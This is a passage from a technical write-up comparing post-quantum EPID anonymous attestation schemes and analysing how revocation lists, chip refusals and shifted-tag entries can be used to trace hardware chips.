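A replacement must avoid the structure that F exploits. One attempt, *A Framework for Efficient Enhanced Privacy ID from Group Actions* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), uses operations that resemble exponentiation but offer no way to multiply two results together. Most other designs use hash functions or lattices.

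### Hiding a secret behind a small error

A lattice tag has the form a·s + e, where a is random and public, s is the chip's secret and e is a small random error. Suppose the modulus is 10,007, a = 4,321 and s = 3. Without an error, the tag would be 2,956, and anyone could divide it by a to recover s. With e = 1, the tag is 2,957, and the same division gives 1,110 instead of 3.

With numbers this small, an attacker could try s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a real scheme, a, s and e are polynomials with hundreds or thousands of coefficients, and multiplication mixes the coefficients. Recovering s then amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to do this, even with a quantum computer.

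The Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors) assumption is that no feasible computation can distinguish a·s + e from a random polynomial. It makes a chip's tags unlinkable, as DDH does for classical tags, provided the chip picks a new a for each signature. Two tags made with the same a would differ only by small errors, so anyone could link them.

As in EPID, the chip cannot send a_i·s plus a new error for each listed pair (a_i, tag_i), because these values would be nearly the same every time and would make the chip traceable.

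### Proofs built from hash functions

*Post-quantum EPID Signatures from Symmetric Primitives* (Boneh, Eskandarian and Fisch, 2019) describes a scheme that uses only ciphers and hash functions. In essence, a chip encrypts a random number r with its secret key and publishes r and the result as its tag. To prove non-revocation, it shows that its key would encrypt each r on the revocation list to a different result from the one listed.

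This calculation lacks the simple algebraic structure that a Schnorr-style proof needs, so the chip needs a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof treats the calculation as a circuit of logic gates, and its size grows with the number of AND gates. Boneh and colleagues therefore chose LowMC, a cipher with 1,374 AND gates, over the more common AES-256, which has 7,616.

In Boneh and colleagues' general scheme, the proof must also show that the issuer's signature on the chip's certificate is valid, which accounts for most of the proof's size. For a group of 2^30 chips (about a billion), an EPID signature is 216.82 MB, which their slides call "way too big". The paper gives 110.81 MB for security against attackers who can query the hash function on a quantum computer. The two figures are probably swapped, because the paper's other sizes roughly double for such attackers.

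A second version, designed for attestation, has much smaller signatures. The issuer hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. The issuer signs the root, and the verifier can check that signature outside the zero-knowledge proof, so the chip only has to prove that its certificate is in the tree. Signatures are 3.45 MB for 2^20 chips and 5.05 MB for 2^30.

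The root changes whenever a chip joins. Jeudy and Sanders write that every existing chip must then run the joining protocol again. The original paper is less strict, because its verifiers accept any root the issuer has signed. However, a chip hides only among the chips in its tree, so it should occasionally fetch a newer certificate to hide among more chips.

None of these figures comes with a list length, but we can estimate how much each entry adds to the proof from the sizes for different groups. Each extra level of the tree adds about 0.16 MB and requires two LowMC calculations. A list entry requires one, so it should add about 80 kB, and 1,000 entries would add about 80 MB. The published sizes for the attestation version are too small to include more than a few entries, so they presumably assume an empty list.

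### The first lattice scheme

EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, in *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, also published in 2019, adapted Brickell and Li's 2007 protocol to lattices. In their scheme, LEPID, the chip picks a small random polynomial q for each entry (a_i, tag_i) and computes three values:

- o = a_i·q + a small error
- d = tag_i·q + a small error
- k = o·s + a small error

These correspond to U, V and W in the 2007 protocol. If the chip made the listed signature, d and k are nearly equal, and the verifier rejects. The chip must also prove in zero knowledge that it formed all three correctly.

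EL Kassem and colleagues ran LEPID on an Intel i9 desktop processor, with parameters that allow for 2^32 chips.

| Entries | Signature | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 836 MB | 361 s | 114 s |
| 100 | 838 MB | 371 s | 117 s |
| 500 | 845 MB | 372 s | 119 s |
| 1,000 | 854 MB | 374 s | 121 s |

Each entry on the revocation list adds only about 18 kB to the proof. Nearly all of the proof's size and time comes from proving that the chip belongs to the group, which the chip must do even when the list is empty.

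### A smaller hash-based scheme

Liqun Chen, who co-designed DAA, and four colleagues published another hash-based scheme in 2024. Its abstract (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2024) describes a new method of signature revocation and support for groups of up to 2^60 chips.

Jeudy and Sanders put its signatures at about 11.8 MB in their text and 11.5 MB in their comparison table, for a revocation list of 1,000 entries and a group of 2^40 chips. They report that signing takes close to 90 seconds. By their account, about 1 MB of the signature does not depend on the list, so each entry adds roughly 11 kB.

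### Taking the list out of the zero-knowledge proof

Jeudy and Sanders released their own lattice scheme as a preprint in July 2025 and presented it at Eurocrypt 2026. As in the classical scheme in Sanders's patent, the chip disguises each entry with public values that the verifier can recompute, so the zero-knowledge proof covers only a few values, however long the list is.

The scheme borrows a tool from Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected for standardisation in 2022. A Falcon public key h is the quotient of two small secret polynomials. For example, if the polynomials were the numbers 58 and 37 and the arithmetic were modulo 10,007, h would be 3,788, because 37 · 3,788 leaves remainder 58 when divided by 10,007. Someone who knows the two secret polynomials, which are called a trapdoor, can take any target u and find small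 x and y for which y + x·h = u. The pair (y, x) is called a short preimage of u. Nobody else can feasibly find one, so a short preimage of a message's hash can serve as a signature on the message.

To sign in the EPID scheme, a chip with the secret s does the following:

1. It picks a random seed and computes c, a value of the form a·s + e that lets it recognise its own signatures on a list and protects it against an attack on reused inputs. It hashes the seed and c to get a pair of polynomials a, and computes tag = a·s + e.
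2. It creates a fresh Falcon key h with a trapdoor and computes t = h·s + e′.
3. For each listed tag, it hashes the new seed and c together with the listed seed and c_i. This gives a pair of small polynomials γ_i. It multiplies each polynomial in γ_i by the matching one in a_i and adds the products to get u_i = γ_i·a_i.
4. It uses the trapdoor to find small x_i and y_i for which y_i + x_i·h = u_i, and includes x_i in the signature.
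5. It makes one zero-knowledge proof that the issuer certified s and that c, tag and t all contain this s with small errors.

The verifier recomputes γ_i and u_i from public values and gets y_i by subtracting x_i·h from u_i. It checks that x_i and y_i are small, then multiplies x_i by t. Since x_i·h is close to u_i, the result is close to u_i·s. The disguised tag, γ_i·tag_i, is close to u_i·s_i, where s_i is the secret behind the entry. So

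x_i·t − γ_i·tag_i = u_i·(s − s_i) + small errors.

If the chip made the listed signature, s − s_i is zero, so only the small errors remain. The verifier rejects the new signature if the difference is small.

### The test in small numbers

Suppose a revoked chip with secret 3 used a_i = (4,321, 1,234) and errors 1 and −1 to make the tag (2,957, 3,701). If the hash gives γ_i = (12, −7), then u_i is 12 · 4,321 − 7 · 1,234, which is 3,186 modulo 10,007, and the disguised tag is 12 · 2,957 − 7 · 3,701 = 9,577.

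With h = 3,788, one short preimage is y = 73 and x = 88, because 73 + 88 · 3,788 leaves remainder 3,186 when divided by 10,007. The table compares two chips that use this h and the error e′ = 1. The difference column shows remainders above half of 10,007 as negative numbers.

| Secret of the signing chip | t | x·t | Difference from 9,577 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,577 | 6,314 | −3,263 | Large, accepted |
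| 3 | 1,358 | 9,427 | −150 | Small, rejected |

The revoked chip might try a different x. With x = 1, the difference would be 1,358 − 9,577, or 1,788 modulo 10,007, which is large enough to pass. But y would then be 3,186 − 3,788 = −602, which the verifier would see is not small. If the verifier allows x and y only up to 100, no choice of x and y gives this chip a difference above 419, so it always fails a threshold of 500.

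The real scheme has the same guarantee. Jeudy and Sanders set the threshold at the largest difference that a revoked chip could produce with permitted values, so the test never misses a revoked chip unless the chip successfully cheats in the zero-knowledge proof.

The verifier rejects an honest chip only if, by chance, every coefficient of the difference for some entry is within the threshold. In the parameters for 1,000 entries, the modulus is about 55.5 billion and the threshold is about 26.4 billion, just below half the modulus, so a random coefficient has about a 95 per cent chance of being within the threshold. The probability that all 2,048 coefficients are within it is about 2^(−141) for one entry and about 2^(−131) for the whole list.

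### Why the public values do not identify the chip

The chip computes x_i and y_i from h, the trapdoor and the public target u_i, without using its secret s. The secret appears only in c, tag and t, which look random under the Ring-LWE assumption, and in the zero-knowledge proof, which does not reveal it.

The argument needs one more step because h is a quotient of two small polynomials, not a truly random polynomial. Under the NTRU assumption, nobody can distinguish the two, so the security proof replaces h with a random polynomial. This removes the trapdoor for finding x_i and y_i. The proof instead works backwards, much as one can fake a Schnorr conversation by choosing the response first. It picks small x_i and y_i, computes u_i from them, and then uses a trapdoor hidden in a_i to find a γ_i that fits. This is possible because a_i and γ_i are outputs of hash functions, which the proof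 treats as random oracles.

It also matters that γ_i is a pair. If it were a single polynomial γ, two signatures with proofs for the same entry would contain values close to γ·a_i·s and γ′·a_i·s. Anyone could multiply each value by the other signature's γ, get two nearly equal results and link the signatures.

### What stays constant and what grows

The paper gives sizes in kilobytes of 1,024 bytes. The seed, h, c, t and the two-part tag take up 45.03 KB and the zero-knowledge proof takes up 73.46 KB, for a fixed part of about 118 KB.

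The rest consists of one polynomial x_i per entry. The signature grows from 171.51 KB with 10 entries to 5,432.95 KB with 1,000, so each additional entry adds 5.31 KB, or about 5,440 bytes. This is 34 times the size of an entry's proof in Intel's classical format.

The size follows from the length of the polynomial. Each x_i has 2,048 coefficients, which are small enough for an efficient encoding to store in about 21 bits each. A random-looking polynomial such as t needs 36 bits per coefficient, or 9 KB in total. With LEPID's method and these parameters, the chip would have to send three such polynomials per entry, or 27 KB, and prove in zero knowledge that it had formed them correctly.

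The chip also has to receive the list. Each entry is about 27 KB and consists of a seed, c_i and a two-part tag, so the list is about five times as large as the preimages produced in response.

| Entries | Signature | Share taken up by preimages | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 KB | 31% | 270 KB |
| 100 | 649 KB | 82% | 2,700 KB |
| 1,000 | 5,433 KB | 98% | 27,000 KB |
| 10,000 | 53,328 KB | 99.8% | 270,000 KB |
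| 100,000 | 532,870 KB | Nearly 100% | 2,700,000 KB |

For the 200 entries in Brickell and Li's example group, a signature would be about 1.2 MB and the list about 5.4 MB. These sizes are manageable for a computer that attests once a day. With 10,000 entries, the signature would be over 50 MB, and a chip without a copy of the list would first have to download more than 250 MB.

The preimages are hard to shrink because the parameters depend on each other. The modulus must be large enough for the verifier to tell small differences from random ones, but a larger modulus makes Ring-LWE easier to break, so the polynomials need more coefficients. The errors cannot be very small either, because an attacker who collected enough tags could then solve for the secret algebraically. The number of coefficients must be a power of two, and the next smaller one, 1,024, would presumably be too weak.

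### How much of the improvement comes from revocation

Jeudy and Sanders say that, with a revocation list of 1,000 entries, their signatures are around 160 times smaller than LEPID's and 2.2 times smaller than those of the 2024 hash-based scheme. The schemes compare differently on how much each entry adds to the signature's size.

| Scheme | Group size | Entries | Signature | Added per entry | Time to sign |
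|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, general version | 2^30 | Not stated | 216.82 MB | At least 80 kB (estimate) | Not given |
| Boneh and colleagues, attestation version | 2^30 | Not stated | 5.05 MB | About 80 kB (estimate) | Not given |
| LEPID | 2^32 | 1,000 | 854 MB | 18 kB | 374 s |
| Hash-based scheme of 2024 | 2^40 | 1,000 | 11.8 MB | About 11 kB | About 90 s |
| Jeudy and Sanders | 2^32 | 1,000 | 5.3 MB | 5.3 KB | Not measured |

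Most of the reduction compared with LEPID comes from a much smaller proof of group membership. Each entry takes up less than a third of the space it does in LEPID and about half the space it does in the 2024 scheme. The signature still grows in proportion to the list, as it does in EPID.

### Speed and the work inside the chip

Jeudy and Sanders published a script for calculating sizes and security levels but left an implementation to future work, so the paper has no running times. They expect the scheme to be faster than the hash-based ones because the proof of non-revocation requires only one Falcon key and one preimage per entry. That is plausible, but timings for ordinary Falcon signatures would underestimate the scheme's running time, since it needs a much larger modulus.

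As in EPID, a chip with the current list could do much of the computation while idle, here by creating h, t and all the preimages. It would have to use a new h each time, because a repeated h would identify the chip.

In the 2007 protocol, a small security chip could hand part of its work to the host. That would be difficult here, because whoever computes the preimages needs the trapdoor, and the trapdoor reveals s. In the toy example, the revoked chip sends t = 1,358. Someone who knows the numbers 58 and 37 behind h can multiply t by 37 to get 211 modulo 10,007. This equals 58·s + 37·e′, and the only small solution is s = 3 and e′ = 1. The chip must therefore compute every preimage itself and keep the trapdoor secret even after signing.

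### How secure the assumptions are

The security proof relies on well-known lattice problems: Ring-LWE, NTRU, finding short solutions to certain random equations, and versions of these problems for vectors of polynomials. Jeudy and Sanders deliberately avoided a new assumption that would have combined NTRU with LWE. The proof also covers lists that contain malformed entries, which they say no other quantum-resistant EPID scheme can provably handle.

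For 1,000 entries, a feasible attacker has an estimated chance of at most about 2^(−125) of forging a signature and 2^(−141) of breaking anonymity. The tags have a wide safety margin, and the zero-knowledge proof is the weaker part.

These estimates leave out a factor from the security proof, which involves guessing which of up to 2^32 chips the attacker will target. Counting that guess would raise the bound for anonymity to about 2^(−109). Jeudy and Sanders follow common practice in leaving it out, and no known attack exploits it. They also ignore the polynomials' algebraic structure when estimating how hard each problem is. Cryptographers generally assume that this structure gives an attacker no significant help, but nobody has proved it.

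## What the list and a chip's refusal reveal

The assumptions behind these schemes keep a signature from revealing which chip made it, but they do not protect a chip that finds its own signature on the list and refuses to sign, because the verifier can see that no signature arrives. Whoever controls the list can therefore use it to find out which signatures a chip has made, even if every entry comes from a valid signature by a certified chip.

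### The anonymity game

In their 2010 paper, Brickell and Li define anonymity as a game between an adversary and a challenger who runs the honest chips. The adversary plays the issuer and generates the group's keys, so the definition covers a manufacturer that tries to identify its own chips.

1. The adversary has the challenger create as many chips as it likes. Each chip joins the group through the normal protocol and keeps its secret f to itself.
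2. The adversary can ask any chip to sign any message, and it chooses the revocation list for each request. The list may contain signatures from the chips and signatures that the adversary made. It can also ask for any chip's private key.
3. The adversary names two chips whose keys it has not asked for, a message, and a list that contains no signature by either chip. The challenger flips a coin and signs with one of the two keys.
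4. The adversary may continue as before, but it may not ask for the two chips' keys or put the new signature on a list.
5. The adversary guesses which chip signed.

The scheme is anonymous if no feasible adversary can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Brickell and Li prove this for their 2010 scheme under the DDH assumption in the random oracle model. The adversary may choose a different list for every request, so the result also means that a chip's signatures do not identify it even when it answers many overlapping lists.

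### Why the game needs its conditions

Without these conditions, the adversary could always win. If it had one chip's secret f, it could compute B^f for the new signature and compare the result with K.

If the list in step 3 contained an old signature by the first chip, that chip would stop without signing, while the second would sign. The response alone would show which chip the challenger had picked.

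The ban on listing the new signature stops the adversary from running the same test later. Otherwise, the adversary could put the signature on a list and ask the first chip to sign something else. If the chip refused, it had made the signature, and if it signed, the other chip had. Tsang and colleagues call this the "trivial attack", and their definition for BLAC excludes it too.

The attack is trivial because every scheme of this kind allows it. Listing a signature is supposed to stop only the chip that made it, so anyone who sees which chip stops signing has identified the signer. The rules of the security game ban this attack, but a real issuer or verifier does not have to follow them.

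Brickell and Li's 2007 proof has the same limit. It compares the protocol with an ideal system in which an incorruptible third party passes messages between chips and verifiers. The third party tells a chip if the manager has revoked it, and the chip may then withdraw. The proof shows that the real protocol reveals no more than this ideal system, but the verifier notices a withdrawal in both.

The newer definition that Jeudy and Sanders use does not account for refusals. When the adversary asks for a signature, the game picks a random chip that the list does not revoke, so the adversary never sees a particular chip refuse. This makes sense for a definition of what signatures reveal, but in practice a verifier often knows which device it is talking to and can therefore tell which chip refused.

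BLAC's definition also covers users whom the list blocks. If both candidates are blocked, either would refuse, so the adversary cannot tell which one the challenger picked. A refusal therefore hides a chip among all the chips with signatures on the list. If the list has only one entry, the refusal identifies the chip as the maker of that signature.

### What happens to a revoked chip's past

When the manager puts a chip's secret f on the private-key revocation list, all the chip's signatures become recognisable, including those it made before anyone stole f. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for revoked chips. They add that the issuer does not know f, so it cannot impose the penalty at will.

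The penalty can fall on the wrong person. If a thief extracts a key from someone else's computer and publishes it, the older signatures belong to the owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

If a chip has made 500 signatures and the manager lists one, the other 499 are still unlinkable under the DDH assumption. This exposes less than older revocation schemes in which an authority publishes a tracing token for each revoked user. According to Jeudy and Sanders, such a token lets anyone trace all of that user's signatures, even those from before the revocation. Designers can limit a token to a certain period, but it still links the user's signatures within that period.

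However, this protection depends on the chip staying away. Once it returns to attest, the verifier can test it against the stored signatures.

### Tracing by refusal

Suppose a service accepts anonymous reports from genuine devices and has stored 64 signatures from last month's reports. Today a customer attests while logged in under her own name. If the service can choose which signatures go on the revocation list, it can find out whether she sent one of those reports.

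The service first lists all 64 signatures. If the chip signs, it made none of them. If the chip refuses, the service lists only half of them. If the chip refuses again, its signature is in that half, and if it signs, its signature is in the other half. The table shows what happens if the chip made signature 37.

| Round | Signatures on the list | Response | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
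| 1 | 1–64 | Refuses | 1–64 |
| 2 | 1–32 | Signs | 33–64 |
| 3 | 33–48 | Refuses | 33–48 |
| 4 | 33–40 | Refuses | 33–40 |
| 5 | 33–36 | Signs | 37–40 |
| 6 | 37–38 | Refuses | 37–38 |
| 7 | 37 | Refuses | 37 |

Six rounds after the first refusal, one signature is left. By then the chip has done about 240 exponentiations, which would take less than three seconds even at 10 milliseconds each. If the chip made several of the 64 signatures, the service can remove the one it has found and repeat the search, using at most seven rounds for each.

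The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of stored signatures, and 21 rounds would be enough for a million. But the first lists would be very long, and the chip's proofs for a list of 500,000 entries would take up 80 MB in Intel's format. A service that already suspects one signature needs only one round, with a single entry on the list.

The service must know that it is dealing with the same chip throughout, and a login or an open connection is enough to show that. Repeated requests need not look suspicious, since SGX providers had to ask a machine to sign again whenever its list was out of date.

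A chip that finds a match reveals less by stopping than by continuing. In the Camenisch–Shoup proof, it would have to send C = 1 for the matching entry, and the verifier would see immediately which listed signature was the chip's. Stopping reveals only that there is a match somewhere on the list.

Tracing by refusal is weaker than tracing by an opening authority, which can trace any signature without the chip's participation. Tracing by refusal requires the chip to come back and respond, and the chip receives every list used to test it.

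### How far the safeguards help

In the 2007 protocol, a chip accepts only lists that the revocation manager has signed, and the manager asks for physical evidence before it adds an entry. A curious service would have no such evidence against 64 honest chips. These requirements are a strong safeguard against a verifier acting alone, if the manager checks the evidence carefully. But they do not restrain the manager, which can sign any list.

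The manager's signature also does not stop a verifier from reusing old lists. Suppose the manager has published 64 versions, each with one more entry than the last. A verifier that has kept them all can send the chip version 64, then version 32, and so on, until it finds the first version the chip refuses. The entry added in that version is the chip's. Every list in this search is genuine, so the verifier needs no help from the manager. The search works only on chips the manager has revoked. A chip could prevent it by remembering the newest version it had seen and rejecting older ones, but Brickell and Li do not require this.

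A single public list for everyone would make tracing slower and easier to notice. Each round of halving would require a new version of the list, and outsiders could see entries disappear and return. If the manager published one version a week, the search in the table would take seven weeks, and the customer would have to attest every week. Meanwhile, any other chips behind the 64 signatures would also be refusing. Brickell and Li assume in their 2007 proof that everyone has the same up-to-date list, but the protocol does not enforce this. A chip that checks the manager's signature cannot tell whether another chip received a different list.

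Because the chip can tell when its own signature is listed, it could also defend itself by refusing all challenges after its first match. This would end the search in the table with 64 candidates left. The service could respond by listing one signature at a time. The chip would sign until its own signature came up, and its only refusal would identify that signature. Tracing would then take up to 64 rounds instead of seven. Permanent refusal would also keep an honest chip out of use if the manager had listed its signature by mistake, even after the manager removed the entry.

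If the chip fetches the list from the manager before it contacts anyone, it can refuse without the verifier seeing an attempt. This works only if the verifier does not otherwise expect the chip to attest and cannot substitute a different list later.

Brickell and Li point out that in the 2007 protocol, a verifier cannot tell whether an attestation ended early because the chip had been revoked or because the other party was never a member of the group. But if the same device signs against one list and fails against another, it is clearly a member, and the list it failed against is the likely cause.

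A verifier can soon tell whether a chip is failing at random or because it is on the list by repeating the failed rounds. If one attestation in 20 fails at random, the probability of two such failures in a row is 1 in 400, and of three is 1 in 8,000. Successful rounds don't need repeating, since a valid signature proves that the chip is not on the list. Intel's SGX service removed even this ambiguity by returning a separate result for keys revoked through a signature.

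The time a chip takes to fail can also reveal which entry it matched. If a chip needed 10 milliseconds per entry and stopped as soon as it found a match, a failure after 0.37 seconds would point to entry 37. The chip should therefore check the whole list before it responds.

### Is an unlisted chip safe from tracing?

Brickell and Li's assurance to the user of an unlisted chip that "nobody can trace him" is too strong, although it is close to what they prove about the signatures themselves.

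A signature that is on no revocation list now may be added to one later, and the next refusal by the chip that made it will then connect the chip to that signature.

Signing can also help a service trace a chip. In rounds 2 and 5 of the table, the chip correctly found that it was not on the list, and each time its signature ruled out half of the candidates. That chip had already found itself on an earlier list, but a service can also trace a chip that never has. Suppose a service knows that two devices sent one report each last night, but not which device sent which. When one of them returns, the service puts the first report's signature on the list. If the chip signs, it must have sent the second report. The anonymity game excludes this case because the list contains a signature by one of the two candidates.

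The user would also have to check both lists, because a verifier sends the chip only the signature revocation list. If the issuer has recovered the chip's key, it may have followed Intel's rule and moved the chip from that list to the private-key revocation list. The chip would then find no match on the list it receives, although anyone with its key could recognise all of its signatures. If the private-key list is public, the chip can look for its own f there, but the signing protocol does not include this check.

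### What the group identifier gives away

A chip must also send the verifier its group identifier, because Intel gives each group its own public key and revocation lists. When groups are based on processor type and security version, as in SGX, the identifier reveals roughly what hardware the machine has and how up to date it is. In Brickell and Li's driving licence example, a licence reveals its group within the issuing state each time its holder proves their age.

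A signature's anonymity set consists of the chips that could have made it, as far as the verifier can tell. With a million chips in one group, the set has nearly a million members. Dividing the chips into groups of 10,000 to keep the lists short reduces the set to 10,000. If the manager has revoked 2 per cent of the group, the set falls to 9,800, because a valid signature rules out the revoked chips.

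The relevant set is often smaller, because a verifier may know that few chips use its service. The table assumes that one chip in a thousand uses it and that these chips are spread randomly over the groups.

| Chips per group | Groups for a million chips | Average number of users per group | Chance that a user is the only one from its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
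| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

With 100 chips per group, the group identifier would work almost like a permanent pseudonym, no matter how strong the signature scheme was. Even groups of 10,000 leave a typical user hidden among only about ten others. The verifier can also combine the identifier with a login time or a network address, which may be enough to single out a chip.

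Small groups also make tracing by refusal easier. A service with 6,400 stored signatures from 100 equally active groups would only have to test the 64 or so from the chip's own group. It would need seven rounds instead of 14, with far shorter lists.

Moving chips to a new group temporarily weakens anonymity for the first and last chips to move. If all but 50 have moved, each remaining chip is anonymous only among those 50. The first chips to join the new group are equally exposed until more arrive. The issuer could have verifiers accept the new group only after many chips had joined, and could close the old group before it became too small, but closing it would shut out the chips that had not yet moved.

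### Different lists for different verifiers

Jeudy and Sanders let each verifier keep its own revocation list, which the original EPID model did not allow. A service can then exclude someone who breaks its rules without persuading a central manager or coordinating with other services. But the service in the tracing example could also list its 64 stored signatures at any time. Jeudy and Sanders acknowledge that a malicious verifier can block a chip by listing that chip's signatures. It can also trace the chip this way, because a chip in their scheme must stop when it finds its own signature on the list.

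Verifiers that share signatures can trace a chip across services. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, Wikipedia uses a blacklist containing only entries from YouTube. If a user fails to authenticate, Wikipedia learns that the user has visited YouTube. BLAC's verifier-specific bases prevent this by default, but EPID's random bases do not depend on the verifier, so any service can list a signature made for another.

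A central manager that gives verifiers different lists can trace chips without an obvious sequence of shrinking lists. It could number the 64 signatures from 0 to 63, write each number as six binary digits, and prepare one list for each digit. Each list would contain the 32 signatures whose numbers have a 1 in that position. Number 37 is 100101 in binary, so its maker would refuse the first, fourth and sixth lists and sign against the others. If six verifiers recognised the same customer and shared the results, they could read off the number. (A chip that signed against all six lists might have made number 0 or none of the 64, and a seventh list with only number 0 would settle this.)

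All six lists would have the same length and could stay unchanged for months, so a chip that received only one would have no sign of the scheme. To detect it, chips or outside auditors would have to compare different verifiers' lists.

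## Entries made in bad faith

A chip cannot tell whether an entry on the revocation list came from a valid signature. The entry contains only the pair (B_i, K_i), without the proof that the signer held a certificate for the secret in K_i. The manager's signature on the list shows who published the pair but not where it came from. Anyone who controls the list can therefore invent entries, and in the 2007 protocol an invented entry can identify a chip that passes its own check and signs normally.

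### A shifted tag

Suppose a verifier has an old signature with the tag (B, K) and wants to recognise the chip that made it. If the tag itself were on the list, the chip would not sign. The verifier instead picks a number d and gets the pair (B, K·B^d) onto the list. Since K = B^f, the second element equals B^(f+d), so the pair looks like a tag from another chip whose secret is f + d.

The target computes B^f, gets K, sees that K differs from K·B^d, and goes on to sign. For this entry it sends U = B^x, V = (K·B^d)^x and W = U^f, with a new random x. But V is then U^(f+d), so

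V = W · U^d.

The verifier knows all four quantities and can test the equation. A chip with secret g sends W = U^g, which satisfies the equation only if g = f.

In the toy group, the chip with f = 7 once made the tag (3, 2). With d = 1, the verifier lists (3, 6), and two chips respond as follows.

| Secret of the signing chip | x | U | V | W | W · U | Made the old signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
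| 7 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 2 | Yes, V = W · U |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 13 | Yes, V = W · U |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 18 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 8 | No |

V differs from W in every row, so all four proofs are valid and nothing looks wrong to the chip.

Brickell and Li do not describe this attack, but it follows from their equations. Their proof lets a verifier test a guess about how the signing chip's secret relates to the listed one. Here the verifier creates the relation, so it does not need to guess. Other relations also work. For example, if the verifier lists (B, K^2), the target's proof satisfies V = W^2.

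Brickell and Li prove their protocol safe on the condition that the listed secret is either uniformly random or known to the verifier. Here "random" has to mean independent of the signing chip's secret as well, because the attack's shifted secret f + d is just as random as f.

Unlike tracing by refusal, tracing with shifted tags takes only one attestation, and that attestation succeeds. A service with 64 stored signatures can list 64 shifted tags, and a customer's next signature shows which of the 64 her chip made, even if it made several. As long as the entries stay on the list, the service can also link every later signature to the same chip.

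The verifier can disguise the entry by raising both halves to a secret power, which changes the base but keeps the exponent f + d. For example, squaring both halves turns (3, 6) into (9, 13). Without this step, a chip that stored every base it had used might find B on the list. If d is a large random number, outsiders who read the list cannot run the test, so only the verifier can track the chip.

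The Camenisch–Shoup proof in the 2010 scheme withstands this attack. For the shifted entry, the quotient B_i^f / K_i is B^(−d), which the verifier can calculate. But the chip raises the quotient to a secret random power before sending it, so the verifier sees a random element, as it would from any other chip.

Either proof can leak information if an entry contains numbers outside the group. Brickell and Li define entries as pairs of group elements, but their chip checks only the manager's signature on the list. Suppose the list contains B_i = 5, which is not in the toy group, and the chip picks x = 3, so that U = 10. A chip with f = 7 sends W = 14, which is outside the group, while a chip with f = 4 sends W = 18, which is inside, so the verifier learns whether f is odd. A malicious host could cause the same leak. The chip can prevent it by checking that both halves of each entry are in the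 group before using them.

### A shifted tag in the lattice scheme

In the lattice scheme of Jeudy and Sanders, a shifted tag would be more dangerous because it could reveal the secret itself. A tag has the form a·s + e, where a is the hash of a public input listed with the tag. An attacker could copy the input from one of the target's signatures, keeping a the same, and add a large random u to the tag.

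Without a special defence, the target would sign. The verifier's test compares x·t with the disguised tag γ·tag, and u makes the difference large, as it should be for an unrevoked chip. But the attacker knows γ·u and can remove it. This leaves

x·e′ − y·s − γ·e,

where e′ is the error in t, and e is the error in the old tag. The attacker knows x, y and γ. Every term is small, so the sum does not wrap around the modulus, and without that wrapping the equation does not hide s.

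The earlier example with the modulus 10,007 shows how much this can give away. The chip with the secret 3 had the tag (2,957, 3,701), and it answered γ = (12, −7) with x = 88, y = 73 and t = 1,358. Now assume that this chip is honest and that the attacker lists (3,957, 5,201), having added 1,000 and 1,500 to the two halves. The disguised tag becomes 1,070, and x·t is 9,427, so the difference is −1,650 modulo 10,007. This is well beyond the threshold of 500, and the chip passes. The attacker's additions account for −1,500 of the difference, which leaves

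−150 = 88·e′ − 73·s − 12·e₁ + 7·e₂.

If every error is −1, 0 or 1, the only whole number that works for s is 3. In the real scheme, s is a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients and one equation would narrow it down less, but further signatures against the same entry would give more equations with the same s. Anyone who found s could recognise all of the chip's signatures.

The chip must therefore never sign against a list that contains an input it has already used. Jeudy and Sanders considered having the chip store all its old inputs, which would work but is inefficient. They also considered having the chip derive each input from its secret, so that it could recognise the input later. By itself, this would let an attacker copy a target chip's input into his own signature and then misbehave. An honest verifier would list that signature, and the target would find its own input on the list and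 refuse to sign.

The solution is to compute the input a by hashing a random seed together with the value c, which has the form H(seed)·s + e. Each signature includes a proof that c contains the signer's certified secret s, so an attacker who copies another chip's c cannot complete the proof. For each entry, the chip recomputes c from the listed seed and its own secret, and stops if the result is close to the listed c. The attacker cannot avoid this check by changing c, because that would also change a, and the old tag would not fit the new a.

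With this defence, the target refuses to sign against the shifted tag, just as it would against its real one. The attacker still learns who made the old signature but does not learn s. The value c takes up about 9 KB of each 27 KB entry.

### Relying on the manager or checking its work

The 2007 scheme relies on the revocation manager to keep invented pairs off the list. The manager verifies each reported signature, and producing a valid signature with the tag (B, K·B^d) requires knowing f + d. Anyone who knew both f + d and d could calculate f, so a verifier that knows only the old tag cannot produce the signature. The check also limits the issuer, which can have signatures by its own chips listed but must know those chips' secrets to sign with them. Entries with known secrets are harmless to other chips.

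A dishonest manager can skip the check and publish any entry it likes. Brickell and Li's remedy is to publish whole signatures so that verifiers can check them. This does little for the chip, which is the party a shifted tag harms, because a verifier that cooperates with the manager has no reason to object.

Brickell and Li say that honest users stay anonymous even if the manager is corrupt. Their security proof supports this, but assumes that everyone verifies each listed signature before adding its tag to a local copy of the list. A chip that follows the protocol as described checks only the manager's signature on the list, so the guarantee does not cover that chip.

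If chips did check every signature, they would have to receive much more data. The table compares the current entries with entries that include the evidence. It leaves out the messages and nonces that a chip would also need.

| Scheme | Entry with the tag only | Entry with the evidence | 1,000 entries with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brickell and Li, 2007 | 408 bytes | About 3 kB | About 3 MB |
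| Intel's software, version 2.0 | 128 bytes | 352 bytes | 352 kB |
| Jeudy and Sanders | 27 KB | At least 118 KB | At least 118 MB |

In the 2010 scheme, checking the evidence would also more than double the chip's computation per entry, because verifying a signature takes as many exponentiations as proving non-revocation, plus a pairing.

A chip could reduce computation by checking each entry once and storing a hash of the list it has checked. This would work well with one central list that changes slowly, but would help less if the chip dealt with many services that each had their own list.

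### Lists that any verifier may write

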